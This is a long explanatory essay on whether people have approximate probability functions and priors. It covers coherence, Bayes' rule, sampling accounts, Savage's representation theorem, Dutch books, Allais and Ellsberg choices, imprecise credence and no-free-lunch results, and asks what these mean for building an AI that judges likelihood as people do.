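# Whether people have approximate probability functions and priors, and whether an AI that reproduces human judgement needs them

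## What it would mean to have a probability function or a prior

People often judge how likely things are, such as whether it will rain, whether a friend will be late, or whether a cough needs a doctor. Probability theory gives exact rules for such judgements, and psychologists have compared people with those rules since the 1950s. One question is whether a person has a *probability function*, an assignment of numbers from 0 to 1 to propositions that obeys the axioms of probability. Another is whether a person has a *prior*, the probabilities a reasoner gives to hypotheses before considering some piece of evidence. Hardly anyone thinks that people have these things exactly, but philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists disagree about whether people have them approximately. The answer matters to anyone who wants to build an AI system that judges likelihood as people do.

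For example, someone might say that there is a 70% chance of rain today and, when asked a little later how likely it is to stay dry, say 40%. It must either rain or stay dry, so the two probabilities should add up to 100%. They add up to 110%, so no probability function can assign both.

Yet this person plans the day well. Suppose that getting soaked is five times as bad as carrying an umbrella. Carrying it is then worthwhile whenever the chance of rain exceeds 20%. The stated 70% and the 60% implied by "40% dry" are both well above that, so the person takes the umbrella either way. Perhaps the person has something close to a probability function and reports it badly, or perhaps planning well doesn't require anything like one.

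### The basic terms

A *credence* is a person's degree of confidence in a proposition, whether or not the person's credences obey the probability axioms. In *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (2024), Rescorla treats credence as primitive. He doesn't define what it is to hold a credence of 0.7 rather than 0.6, and he observes that most researchers who work with Bayesian models don't either.

Under the axioms, probabilities are numbers between 0 and 1, and the full set of possibilities has probability 1. If two events cannot both happen, the probability that one or the other happens is the sum of their probabilities. In Rescorla's example, the chance that either Seabiscuit or War Admiral wins a race is the chance that Seabiscuit wins plus the chance that War Admiral wins. Two consequences matter most for the study of people. The probabilities of a proposition and its negation add up to 1, which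 is the rule the rain forecaster broke, and "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone.

A set of credences or stated probabilities is *coherent* if it satisfies these axioms. Coherence differs from *calibration*, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Someone in the Sahara who forecasts a 70% chance of rain and a 30% chance of dry weather every morning is coherent but badly calibrated.

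Bayesians treat the probability axioms as norms for credences. According to Rescorla, an agent is rational to the extent that her credences satisfy the axioms. Whether people's credences do satisfy them is a separate, factual question. Lopez, in *Epistemology, Probability, and Science*, describes the problem of logical omniscience: the axioms require certainty in every logical truth, but there are infinitely many of these, and some are too complex for any human to grasp. So no person has an exact probability function over everything that logic covers, and the argument depends heavily on what "approximate" means.

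Priors come in with learning. Besides the prior, a reasoner who learns from evidence needs a *likelihood*, which is how probable the evidence would be if a given hypothesis were true. Bayes' rule combines the two into a *posterior*, the probabilities given to hypotheses after the evidence has come in. For a hypothesis H and evidence E the rule reads:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

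If 1% of people have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but wrongly flags 9% of healthy people, then someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. The prior is 0.01 and the likelihoods of a positive result are 0.90 for the ill and 0.09 for the healthy, so the posterior is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0891). Among 10,000 people, 90 of the 100 who are ill test positive, as do 891 of the 9,900 who are healthy, so only 90 of the 981 positives are ill. A person who estimates the chance at about 90% has considered the likelihood but left out the prior, a mistake that Lopez and others call the base-rate fallacy.

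The same example shows that "prior" is a relative term. The 9% probability after the first test is the prior for the second, and a second positive result raises it to about 50% if the two tests err independently. People could therefore have priors without being born with them, since a prior can come from an hour's experience or a lifetime's.

*Inductive bias* is a wider notion than a prior. It is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another that fits the data equally well. Someone who sees the numbers 2, 4, 8 may expect 16 next (double each time) or 14 (add 2, then 4, then 6). Both rules fit the numbers, so which one the person expects depends on their inductive bias. In a Bayesian model, the prior supplies this bias. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the prior might represent knowledge from other experiences, a general preference for simple hypotheses,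 or innate limits on which hypotheses come to mind.

Every learner that generalises has an inductive bias, but a prior also has a definite strength, which determines how much evidence is needed to overcome it. If a learner gives the rule "double the last number" a prior probability of 0.9 and a rival rule 0.1, evidence nine times as probable under the rival makes the two rules equally probable. A creature that simply doubles the last number has an inductive bias but not a prior, because its bias has no strength that evidence could be weighed against.

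### Four readings of the claim

"People have a probability function" can mean quite different things, and much of the quarrel comes from switching between them.

On the most modest reading, a person has a probability function if one can describe their choices, whether or not it exists in their head. This is called an *as-if representation*. An observer looks at what the person prefers, or which bets they find fair, and works out probabilities that would make sense of the behaviour. In *Subjective Probability as Sampling Propensity*, Icard traces this approach to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, two founders of the theory of subjective probability. He points out that it applies to any agent that behaves in the right way, whatever goes on inside. That may be a strength for an economist, but Icard counts it as a weakness for psychology, because the probabilities that fit the behaviour need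 not be the ones that produce it, if any do.

A much bolder reading is that the brain represents the numbers themselves. Some neuroscientists have proposed that the firing rates of neurons directly encode probabilities or quantities computed from them. This is plausible for a simple perceptual variable, whose distribution may be fully described by an average and a spread. It is far less plausible for everyday knowledge, as Icard illustrates with an objection from the philosopher Gilbert Harman. If a room may contain any combination of a chair, a lamp, a window, a sink and a stove, there are 32 possible rooms and 80 conditional probabilities that one might ask about, such as how likely a chair is in a room with a window. With 40 things there are more than a trillion possible rooms, and nobody has stored a probability for each. The numbers would also have to be precise, yet it seems absurd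 to ask whether a person's credence that the room contains a chair is 0.81 or 0.81001.

Icard's own proposal avoids the storage problem. On the *sampling account*, the mind draws a few examples from an internal model and judges probability from those. He illustrates this with a small network that has one switch for each of the five objects and a weight for each pair, positive if the two tend to occur together and negative if they don't. The switches flip on and off at random, each influenced by the others, and the network's state is sampled every so often to give one imagined room. To estimate how likely a room with a window and a lamp is to have a chair, we hold the window and lamp switches on, let the others run, and check the chair switch in each sample. In the long run, it will be on in 81% of these rooms. If the stove and sink are held on instead, the figure is 24%. The ten weights determine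 the answers to all 80 such questions, so the network doesn't need to store the answers themselves.

This account can explain the rain forecaster's answers. Suppose the forecaster's internal model produces rain 65% of the time. When asked about rain, the forecaster imagines ten days like this one, finds rain on seven, and answers 70%. When asked later about dry weather, the forecaster imagines ten more, finds four dry, and answers 40%. Each of those results occurs about a quarter of the time. The two answers add up to 110%, even though the model that produced them is coherent.

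Icard argues that a mind that holds an internal model and draws samples from it does have probabilities. He requires a subjective probability to capture how plausible things look to the agent, respond to evidence, and help to guide action, and the tendencies of the internal model can meet all three requirements. *Probabilistic Biases Meet the Bayesian Brain*, an article that also defends sampling, puts forward the hypothesis that the brain neither represents probabilities nor calculates with them. The disagreement is largely about the word "represent", since both describe a mind that samples from a model. Icard also accepts that this account does not cover every probability judgement. He finds it very likely that P and NP, two classes of computational problems, are distinct. He bases this on expert opinion and mathematical evidence, and surely not on being able to imagine more worlds in which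 they are distinct.

On the remaining reading, people have inductive biases and rules of thumb, but nothing that should be called a probability function or a prior. A dark sky might prompt someone to give a 70% chance of rain, while a memory of last week's sunshine prompts them to say "40% dry". These answers come from different cues, so they aren't inaccurate reports of a common source. Deciding whether to take an umbrella requires only the rule "if the sky is dark, take it". The forum post *Against strong bayesianism* is close in spirit to this view, since it says Bayesian ideas are of little use for thinking about human reasoning, though it doesn't object to Bayesian statistics.

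Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, recommend staying agnostic, which is a weaker position than denial. They argue that a Bayesian model that predicts behaviour well is a useful instrument, but that its success does not yet show that the mind contains what the model contains. They also point to rival ways of representing uncertainty that cognitive scientists seldom try. One of them, imprecise probability, lets a credence be a range, which fits the forecaster's answers. If the credence in rain runs from 60% to 70%, the credence in dry weather runs from 30% to 40%, and a person who reports the top of the range each time will say "70% rain" and "40% dry". Rescorla replies that many Bayesian models are well confirmed and explain more than their non-Bayesian rivals, and that this is good reason to think them approximately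 true.

*Realism and instrumentalism in Bayesian cognitive science* argues that this dispute is independent of the distinction between models that only map inputs to outputs and models that describe the machinery in between. A scientist can believe an input-output model is literally true of what a system does, or use a detailed model of neurons only because it is convenient.

### Two senses of "approximate"

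Sometimes the claim is that a person's judgements lie near those of some coherent function. A coherent pair of answers from the forecaster would have the form p and 1 − p. The pair nearest to 0.7 and 0.4, measured by the sum of the squared differences, is 0.65 and 0.35, which subtracts half of the 0.1 surplus from each answer.

Every set of answers has a nearest probability function, so the existence of one isn't evidence that a person has an approximate probability function. Someone who says "90% rain" and "60% dry" also has 0.65 and 0.35 as the nearest coherent pair, but the squared distance is 25 times as great. The evidence depends on how small the distance is, how many questions it covers, and how it is measured. Two hundred answers about rain, wind, cancelled trains and all their combinations would be a much harder test than two answers about rain, because a single function has to lie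 near the whole set at once.

Saying that someone has an approximate probability function can also mean that their procedure for judging would become coherent with more computation. This is the case on the sampling account, where people estimate probabilities by drawing samples from a mental model. If the model makes rain 65% likely, an estimate from ten draws is typically off by about 15 percentage points. With a thousand draws it is typically off by about 1.5, and the estimates for "rain" and "dry" add up to roughly 100%.

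Neither kind of approximation guarantees the other. A person who draws a single example per question can only answer 0% or 100%, and may say that both rain and dry weather are certain. Those two answers are as incoherent as two answers can be, yet the procedure would still converge with more draws. Conversely, a person who has learned by rote to say "65" and "35" gives coherent answers, but no amount of further thought will extend the habit to a new question. Convergence to coherent answers also depends on using the same internal model each time a question is asked. Icard notes that a change of wording may lead someone to build two different models for the same question. More draws then make each answer more stable, but the two answers still disagree.

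Levy, in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are (Epistemically) Rational?*, objects to saying that the mind approximates. A physicist who approximates is either making a deliberate, low-effort attempt at a problem or using a method that can get as close to the solution as she likes. Levy argues that ordinary minds typically do neither. In one well-known model of how people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall, the data are consistent with people running three to seven mental simulations per judgement, orders of magnitude fewer than a physicist would accept. Levy concludes that the mind "simply works as it does", though the modeller's algorithm may be an approximation in the field it comes from.

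Levy's argument seems right as a warning against calling people approximately rational. It is a weaker objection to the claim that people have an internal model with probabilities implicit in it, because the argument holds even if the sampling models are true. If they are true, the small number of draws is a fact about people that is useful for predicting their mistakes.

### What a builder would need to know

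In practice, the question is what a builder must know about people to make a system that gives the judgements they would give, including on questions they have not been asked. The measure of success is *human-likeness*, which is how well a model predicts people's actual responses, including their errors and variation. On the medical test, a coherent system answers 9%, but if most people give a much higher answer, a human-like system must do so too.

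The four readings matter when the builder wants to predict answers to new questions, since a table of people's answers would be enough for questions they have already answered. If people carry stored numbers, the builder has to measure those numbers. If they sample, the builder needs their internal model and the number of draws, and can then derive both the sensible answers and the characteristic errors. An as-if function fitted to choices may predict further choices well but still fail to predict the 110%. If people have only rules of thumb, the builder needs the rules and an account of which cue triggers which rule, and has little reason to expect that answers about rain will help predict answers about trains.

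The builder also has to decide which judgements to copy. Icard cites the statistician I. J. Good's distinction between *psychological probability*, which one can infer from what people say and do, and *subjective probability*, the same judgements after the person has reflected and tried to make them consistent. The forecaster would probably change one of the numbers if shown that they sum to 110%. The builder can try to reproduce the answers from before or after that correction, and each choice requires different data.

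Choices and bets test the as-if reading, which fails for anyone who judges "A and B" more likely than A, since no probability function gives that order. Recordings from neurons are evidence about whether the brain stores probabilities as numbers. The sampling account predicts that the probability a person states in answer to the same question will vary from one time to the next, and will vary less when the person draws more samples.

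Experiments on prediction and learning infer the prior that would have led people to their conclusions. In one such method, *iterated learning*, each learner's answers become the next learner's data, so the answers gradually come to reflect the learners' own biases. These results establish that people have an inductive bias. They support a prior in the full sense only if the same prior also predicts how people respond to new evidence and new questions. If the experimenter has to fit a new prior to every task, the view that people have no such prior explains the results just as well. Comparisons with language models show which kinds of system can produce human-like answers, but not how people produce theirs.

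*How does the brain compute with probabilities?* (2024) raises the possibility that the brain has learned to represent and handle probabilities in different ways for different tasks. If so, a finding about how people see depth or reach for a cup would not settle how they judge that there is a 70% chance of rain.

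## Whether preferences and bets reveal a probability function

People's choices depend partly on how likely they think things are, so one way to look for a probability function is to work backwards from their choices. Frank Ramsey sketched how to do this in a 1926 essay, and the statistician Leonard Savage published a full system in 1954. Philosophers call this kind of result a *representation theorem*. It shows that if a person's preferences obey certain axioms, then some probability function fits those preferences. Hardly anyone disputes the mathematics, but it remains an open question whether people obey the axioms, and whether obeying them would amount to having a probability function.

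### Reading a credence off a choice

A choice reflects both what a person expects and what they want. Someone who pays a lot for an umbrella may be almost sure of rain, or may hate getting wet. To separate the two, Ramsey started from a proposition that the person doesn't care about in itself, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose someone likes cake, and is equally happy to get it only if the coin lands heads or only if it lands tails. Their credence in heads must then be one half.

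We can now use the coin to measure desires. Let nothing count as 0 and cake as 1. If a biscuit is exactly as good as a coin toss between cake and nothing, it counts as 0.5. If a sandwich is exactly as good as a toss between cake and a biscuit, it counts as 0.75. Suppose we offer the forecaster who says "70% rain" and "40% dry" a gamble that gives cake if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. If the forecaster would swap a biscuit for this gamble but would not swap a sandwich for it, the credence in rain lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Comparing other rewards with further tosses makes the scale finer, and the value of a reward exactly as good as the gamble equals the credence in rain.

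Elliott, in *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's theorem "somewhat incomplete". Savage supplied a complete theorem, which derives both probabilities and *utilities* (numbers for how much a person wants each outcome) from preferences alone. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes how he combined two kinds of earlier result. Bruno de Finetti's theorem about bets took the value of money as given and derived probabilities, while John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given and derived utilities.

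In Savage's system, as Denti (2015), in *Subjective Expected Utility*, sets it out, an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. Leaving the umbrella at home assigns "soaked" to the rainy states and "dry, with free hands" to the others. In plain words, the main axioms are:

- The person can rank any two acts, and whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- If two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act the person prefers.
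- A consequence that is better in one state is better in every state.
- Someone who would rather win a prize on rain than on snow would still rather do so if the prize were larger or smaller.
- It is possible to divide the states so finely that changing what happens in any one part never reverses a clear preference.

Baccelli and Hartmann (2023) point out in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that Savage used that name for an informal idea behind both the second and third axioms. The idea is that if you would prefer an act if some event happened, and would also prefer it if the event didn't happen, you should prefer it outright.

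If someone's preferences obey Savage's axioms, there is exactly one probability function with which they always prefer the act with the higher *expected utility* (the sum of each consequence's utility times its probability). The utilities are unique too, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. Savage's approach also gives a quick way to measure a credence. Suppose someone is offered bets that each pay £10. They would rather bet on rain than on drawing one of 64 marked balls from an urn of 100, but would rather bet on drawing a marked ball than on rain if 66 are marked. If they think every ball is equally likely to be drawn, their credence in rain is between 0.64 and 0.66. Because the prize is always the same, we don't need to know how much they value £10.

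The axioms require a person to rank every pair of acts. With only ten states and three consequences, there are 59,049 acts and about 1.7 billion pairs. Some of these acts are bizarre, such as one that leaves you soaked if and only if the day is dry. A comment on the LessWrong post *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability* says that the axiom about fine division concerns the structure of the world, so it is odd to present it as a requirement of rationality.

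Assuming the third axiom can also distort the measurement. If the forecaster's credence in rain is 0.7 but cake is only 80% as enjoyable in wet weather, the gamble on rain is worth 0.56. An observer who assumed cake is equally good in any weather would mistake 0.56 for the credence.

### The Dutch book argument

De Finetti measured credences by betting prices. Clarke and Staffel (2022) explain in *Are Credences Different from Beliefs?* that someone with a credence of 0.7 regards 70p as a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the proposition is true. If the forecaster uses both stated probabilities in this way, a bookmaker can sell them a rain ticket for 70p and a dry ticket for 40p. Exactly one ticket wins, so the forecaster pays £1.10, gets £1 back and loses 10p whether or not it rains.

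If the two credences had added up to 0.9 instead, the bookmaker would have bought the tickets from the forecaster for 90p and collected £1. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is a *Dutch book*. A bookmaker can make one against anyone whose betting prices break the axioms of probability, but no finite set of bets at prices that obey the axioms can guarantee a loss.

This argument is about what credences should be like. It doesn't show that people's credences are coherent, since few of us meet a bookmaker who knows all our prices and can make us trade at them. A forecaster who bought the first ticket could also decline the second. The argument assumes that someone who finds each bet fair on its own will also find the pair fair, but a cautious person may not.

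Ramsey relied little on the bookmaker. He complained that an incoherent person's choices would depend on how the options were presented. The rain ticket and the dry ticket together pay exactly £1, so someone who values them at £1.10 is putting two prices on the same thing. That seems a fault even if nobody exploits it. People could easily have this fault, and experiments on the probabilities they state measure how often they do.

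The price a person will pay for a bet is sometimes a poor guide to their credence. A second million pounds is usually worth less to a person than the first, which is one reason Ramsey measured desires instead of money. No one would pay much for a ticket that wins only if a war destroys the currency, however likely they thought the war was.

### Choices that break the axioms

The economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people violate Savage's second axiom. Both choices involve a lottery with 100 tickets, and you hold one ticket at random.

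| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | £1 million | £1 million |
| B | nothing | £5 million | £1 million |
| C | £1 million | £1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | £5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B because A makes them rich for certain. They also prefer D to C because the prize in D is much larger and a 10% chance of winning is hardly worse than an 11% chance. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same in A as in B, and the same in C as in D, so by the second axiom they should not affect either choice. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets, so no set of utilities gives A a higher expected utility than B and also gives D a higher expected utility than C.

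Savage was drawn to A and D at first, but changed his mind after working through the choices this way. Reflection can therefore change preferences as well as probability judgements. The case is weak evidence against people having probability functions, because everyone in it knows the chances. A person could assign exactly 1%, 10% and 89% to the three groups of tickets and still pay extra for certainty. Savage's theorem could not recover a probability function from that person's preferences, but the person might still have one.

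Daniel Ellsberg's choices bear more directly on belief. In a version from a comment under *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, an urn holds 300 balls. A hundred are red, and the other 200 are green or blue in unknown proportions. Someone may prefer a bet on red to a bet on green, but also prefer a bet on green-or-blue to a bet on red-or-blue. If g is the probability of green, the first preference requires g to be less than 1/3. Green-or-blue has probability 2/3 and red-or-blue has probability 1 − g, so the second preference requires g to be more than 1/3, and no probability function fits both preferences.

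The prize is the same in every bet, so attitudes to money can't explain the pattern. The person may have no definite credence in green, or may think green has a probability of exactly 1/3 but dislike betting when the chances are unknown. The four bets do not distinguish between these states of mind.

### Whether fitting the choices is enough

According to the encyclopedia article *Decision Theory*, a defender of expected utility lays down axioms for preferences, argues that rationality requires them, and then proves that preferences which obey them match some probability function and some utilities. The proof shows that a person who obeys every axiom behaves *as if* maximising expected utility. It takes a further argument to conclude that the person has those probabilities.

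In *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, Zynda objects that the same preferences also fit degrees of belief that break the probability axioms. One example is b = 9p + 1, where p is a probability function, so b runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. If p gives rain 2/3 and dry weather 1/3, b gives them 7 and 4. These are the forecaster's 70% and 40%, written as marks out of ten, and they add up to 11, which is more than the 10 that b gives to certainty.

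Changing the decision rule makes up for the difference between b and p. Expected utility adds up p × u over the states, where u is the utility of the outcome in each. Since p equals (b − 1)/9, adding up (b − 1) × u ranks the acts in the same order. Suppose carrying an umbrella has a utility of −1 in any weather, getting soaked −5, and staying dry without an umbrella 0. With p, carrying it is worth −1 and leaving it behind is worth −5 × 2/3, or about −3.3. With b, carrying it is worth 6 × (−1) + 3 × (−1) = −9, and leaving it behind is worth 6 × (−5) + 3 × 0 = −30. The second pair of figures is nine times the first, so the forecaster takes the umbrella under either description. The bookmaker gains nothing either, because the new rule sets the fair prices of the tickets at about 67p and 33p.

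The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accept that the derived functions need not be the person's real beliefs and desires, but suggest that real beliefs and desires best explain why the functions fit. Simplicity favours p over b, but it is a weaker consideration for actual people, because they break the axioms and so there is no perfect fit to explain.

One can also reply that p and b are the same attitude on two scales, much as 20°C and 68°F are the same temperature. *Realism and representations in decision theory* examines when two such representations are equivalent. It distinguishes numerical, scalar and structural realism about credences, and develops the structural kind, which lets a realist treat the relations among credences as real without attaching importance to the particular numbers. This seems the right reply to the 9p + 1 example, but it means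 that numbers derived from choices need not be the ones people would report. To find out whether the forecaster uses Zynda's scale, one would need evidence other than choices. For instance, one could ask the forecaster for the chance of something impossible, which would be 10% on that scale.

Meacham and Weisberg conclude that representation theorems can neither define degrees of belief nor justify the rule that they should obey the probability axioms. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007, on different grounds, that credences cannot simply be patterns of preference. They imagined a Zen monk who looks across a valley and believes that the mountain opposite is Everest, but who is indifferent among all outcomes. He has credences but no preferences. Eriksson and Hájek would leave credence undefined. As Norby reports in *Uncertainty without all the doubt*, they think the concept is justified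 because it explains behaviour, inference and feeling.

A follower of Ramsey could answer that the monk would bet on Everest if he wanted anything. He may be right, but if the monk came to care about money, he might also come to see the evidence differently. Choice therefore looks more like an effect of credence than a definition of it, though it can still be good evidence of credence, as a raised temperature is of infection.

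### What a credence might be

On the traditional view, a credence is an attitude like belief that comes in degrees. In his exchange with Staffel, Roger Clarke says that belief is a special case of credence, as a circle is a special case of an ellipse. The best argument for the view is that credences explain how people act. Someone unsure about rain may leave the washing out for another ten minutes but refuse to plan an outdoor wedding. A middling credence in rain explains both choices. A plain belief that it will rain wouldn't explain leaving the washing out, and a plain belief that it will stay dry wouldn't explain refusing to plan the wedding. Clarke insists that credence is not a feeling of confidence, and cites Ramsey's observation that people often feel almost nothing about what they are surest of.

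If a belief is just a high enough credence, a person can have beliefs that can't all be true. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing. A person who believes whatever is at least 99% likely will believe that each ticket will lose and that one will win. Clarke replies that belief may require more, such as a credence that stays high when the person learns other things.

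Norby objects that credences are too unstable to explain much. In his example, Lot has bought a ticket with a tiny chance of a huge prize. If someone raises the matter, Lot says that he very probably can't afford a new car this year. When he pictures himself driving to work, he doesn't think about the ticket, and he takes it as certain that he can't afford a new car. Norby thinks that people retrieve a few possibilities from memory at each decision and spread their confidence over those. The stored memory persists between decisions, but it has no credence attached. This also counts against the as-if reading, since no single function makes Lot both certain and slightly unsure of the same thing.

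One could attribute a different set of credences to Lot in each situation, but Norby thinks this only redescribes the problem. Norby's account of the psychology is close to the sampling account, on which Icard thinks people do have probabilities. If the ticket comes to Lot's mind with a stable frequency in each kind of situation, an AI builder could model that frequency and predict when he will sound certain. Otherwise, knowing what he said yesterday is little help in predicting this.

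Other philosophers treat the degree as part of what a person believes. Buchanan and Dogramaci (2024) argue in *Belief about Probability* that having a high credence in rain is believing that the chance of rain is high. Moon and Jackson defend a similar view in *Credence* and note that even a young child can believe that Sally is probably at the mall. On this view the forecaster has two beliefs about chances that conflict, as people's beliefs about many things do, and we need not suppose a coherent function behind them.

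The philosopher David Christensen asks what kind of probability such beliefs could be about. If someone is 0.4 confident that Jocko cheated in a test, the belief is surely not about that person's own confidence, nor about how often people like Jocko cheat. Moon and Jackson answer that it is about probability in the everyday sense in which 567 × 123 = 69,741 seems unlikely before you multiply and very likely afterwards. The equation was true all along, so this probability can't be a frequency. Another objection is that two people with different evidence would each be right about the chance of rain given their own evidence, and so wouldn't really disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that each should use their own current evidence to judge the other's belief.

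Advocates of *imprecise credence* replace the single probability function with a set of them. This accounts well for the choices people make about the urn. If the set includes every possible share of green balls, and the person judges each bet by the lowest probability of winning that any function in the set gives, then red scores 1/3, green 0, green-or-blue 2/3 and red-or-blue 1/3. The person therefore prefers red to green and green-or-blue to red-or-blue, a combination that no single probability function can produce.

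The limits of a set of probability functions are as precise as any single number, so one can ask why a credence in rain should run from 0.6 rather than 0.601. A very wide set can also prevent learning. However many red balls someone draws from an unfamiliar urn, the set may still contain a prior that the draws have barely changed, so the range of estimates never narrows. Excluding such priors solves this, but someone has to decide how much a prior must respond to evidence to be included.

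Richard Holton and Terence Horgan doubt that people have credences at all. Moon and Jackson class them as eliminativists about credence who still accept that people have ordinary beliefs. The argument for this view starts from the fact that a mind can keep track of only a little. A person who intends to catch the nine o'clock train can plan the rest of the day around it without weighing the alternatives again. A plain belief settles a question of fact in much the same way, and a mind that kept a credence for every proposition could not settle any question with so little effort.

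The obvious reply is that uncertain people do act as if belief comes in degrees, as with the washing and the wedding, and Norby agrees that plain belief can't explain this. An eliminativist might say that the person has a plain belief that it will "probably" rain. Moon and Jackson would call that belief a credence, so here the two sides disagree mainly about the word "credence". Dualists accept both plain beliefs and credences and give them different roles. In an example that Moon and Jackson discuss, someone sees Rachel's coat and tells a friend that Rachel is in the office. If the police ask for a list of everyone who was there on the day of a murder, the same person says only that Rachel was very probably in.

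### How far the theory describes people

Ramsey assumed that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. He did not think this theory was true, and he knew that psychologists had given it up, but he compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which remains useful although physicists know that it is false. *Ramsey's Psychological Theory of Belief* notes that in his essay he also expected measurements of belief to be approximate, and better in some cases than in others, as measurements in physics are.

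People's choices in Allais's and Ellsberg's problems suggest that Ramsey's theory stops working when a certain outcome is on offer or when the chances are unknown. Within those limits, a probability function can compactly describe someone's choices, and the Dutch book argument gives the person a reason to keep to one. But three different minds would all pay about 67p for the rain ticket: one that stores a probability of 2/3 for rain, one that uses Zynda's scale, and one that imagines thousands of days and counts the wet ones. A builder therefore cannot tell from the price which of them to copy.

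## The argument that coping with an uncertain world requires approximate priors

Betting prices cannot show whether a person stores a probability of rain or imagines rainy days and counts them. Some psychologists and philosophers therefore argue from what people achieve. People learn from very little evidence, and nobody could do that without expecting some things more than others. The argument has five steps:

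1. Data never settle which generalisation is right, because many generalisations fit any finite set of observations equally well.
2. People nevertheless generalise well from few observations.
3. So people favour some generalisations before they see the data.
4. Such preferences lead to success only if they roughly fit the world.
5. So people have approximate priors.

Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, defends the early steps, which are hard to deny. Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, gives a bold version of the conclusion, saying that every learner that generalises at all has a prior, since even treating all hypotheses as equally likely is a prior. The main difficulty is getting from the fourth step to the fifth, because a preference can fit the world without taking the form of probabilities.

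### Why data are not enough

Suppose a new bus has been on time on each of its first three mornings. A Bayesian learner can represent what they expected beforehand with a *Beta prior*, written Beta(a, b), which is a probability distribution over the bus's long-run rate of being on time. After seeing the bus arrive on time on s of n mornings, the learner assigns a probability of (a + s)/(a + b + n) to it being on time the next morning.

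One learner starts with Beta(1, 1), which makes every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and predicts 4/5, or 0.80. Another starts with Beta(10, 10), which concentrates on rates near one half, and predicts 13/23, or about 0.57. Both have seen the same mornings and follow Bayes' rule, so their predictions differ only because their priors do. The difference shrinks as data accumulate, and after 90 punctual mornings out of 100 they predict 0.89 and 0.83.

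There is no agreed neutral prior that lets the data alone decide. *The Bayesian Sampler* describes the choice of a generic Beta prior as contentious. Thomas Bayes suggested Beta(1, 1), and Pierre-Simon Laplace later adopted it. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), came from the wish for a prior that doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the rate, and it gives a probability of 0.875 for the bus on the fourth morning. Haldane's prior, which approaches Beta(0, 0), gives almost 1. Statisticians have proposed all three as expressions of ignorance, but the three lead to different predictions from the same data.

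People can learn what to expect, but not from nothing. Perfors compares a learner to an English typewriter with endless paper, which could produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. The documents it could produce are like the hypotheses the learner could represent, and the documents already typed are like the hypotheses the learner is considering. Any process that added hypotheses to the first set would have to follow a rule, and whatever that rule could produce would have been possible for the learner all along. This is a good argument that every learner starts with a range of possibilities, but it doesn't yet show that the learner gives each of them a probability.

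### No free lunch

The *no-free-lunch theorems* make the need for an inductive bias precise. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with a person who gets a bowl of oatmeal every day and tries to predict whether it will be tasty. Over three days there are eight possible histories of tasty and not tasty bowls. There are 128 possible prediction methods, since a method has to answer yes or no in each of seven situations: before the first bowl, after each of the two possible first bowls, and after each of the four possible pairs.

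All 128 methods do equally well overall. Someone who always predicts "tasty" makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Someone who begins with "tasty" and then predicts that each bowl will be like the last has the same record, though in different histories. If all eight histories are equally probable, every method is wrong half the time on average.

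The assumption that all histories are equally probable is extreme. It implies that eating two tasty bowls doesn't make the third more likely to be tasty, because "tasty, tasty, tasty" and "tasty, tasty, nasty" have the same probability. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert, who proved the original results, doesn't recommend the assumption either. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) uses it as a mathematical tool and concludes that a method's success depends on how well it is aligned with the distribution of problems it is applied to.

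Wolpert's best example is *cross-validation*, in which a scientist compares several methods by testing each on data it hasn't used, and picks the one that does best. Suppose a colleague picks the one that does worst. We have no reason to expect the scientist to do better than the colleague on new cases unless we assume something about the problems they face. Yet nobody would do what the colleague does. Wolpert concludes that scientists share an implicit prior about which problems the world contains, that it is very hard to write down, and that nobody disputes it. If he is right, people can rely on a bias they are unable to state.

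The world seems to have structure that learners can exploit. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the learning problems we care about have a lot in common, and that neural networks have biases that suit these problems. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that induction provably works for a learner who prefers the simplest theory that fits, given a general bias towards structured environments. It acknowledges that trusting induction because it has worked before is circular. That is a problem for justifying induction, but it matters much less for whether people have approximate priors, since a bias can work even if nobody can justify it.

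Wolpert also warns that knowing the world has structure is not enough to choose a method, because the method has to suit the particular structure, as step 4 requires. But the bias need not be the same for every problem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods take both data and a model as input, and that the model supplies the bias for each application. A person could similarly expect a straight line in one task and a repeating cycle in another, without a prior that covers both.

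### Bias and variance

Griffiths explains why a learner can do better by considering fewer possibilities. He generated points from a quadratic curve, added random noise, and gave the noisy points to three learners. The first could fit only straight lines, the second quadratics, and the third polynomials up to the eighth degree. The third learner can represent everything the others can, and always fits the given points at least as closely.

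Griffiths repeated this with 100 sets of ten points. The straight lines varied little from set to set but always missed the bend. The eighth-degree curves were about right on average, but individual curves swung wildly because they followed the noise. The quadratics were close to the truth and stable. When he used 100 points in each set, the eighth-degree curves became almost as stable as the quadratics.

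The general result is that a learner's average squared error on new cases has three parts:

average squared error = noise + bias² + variance

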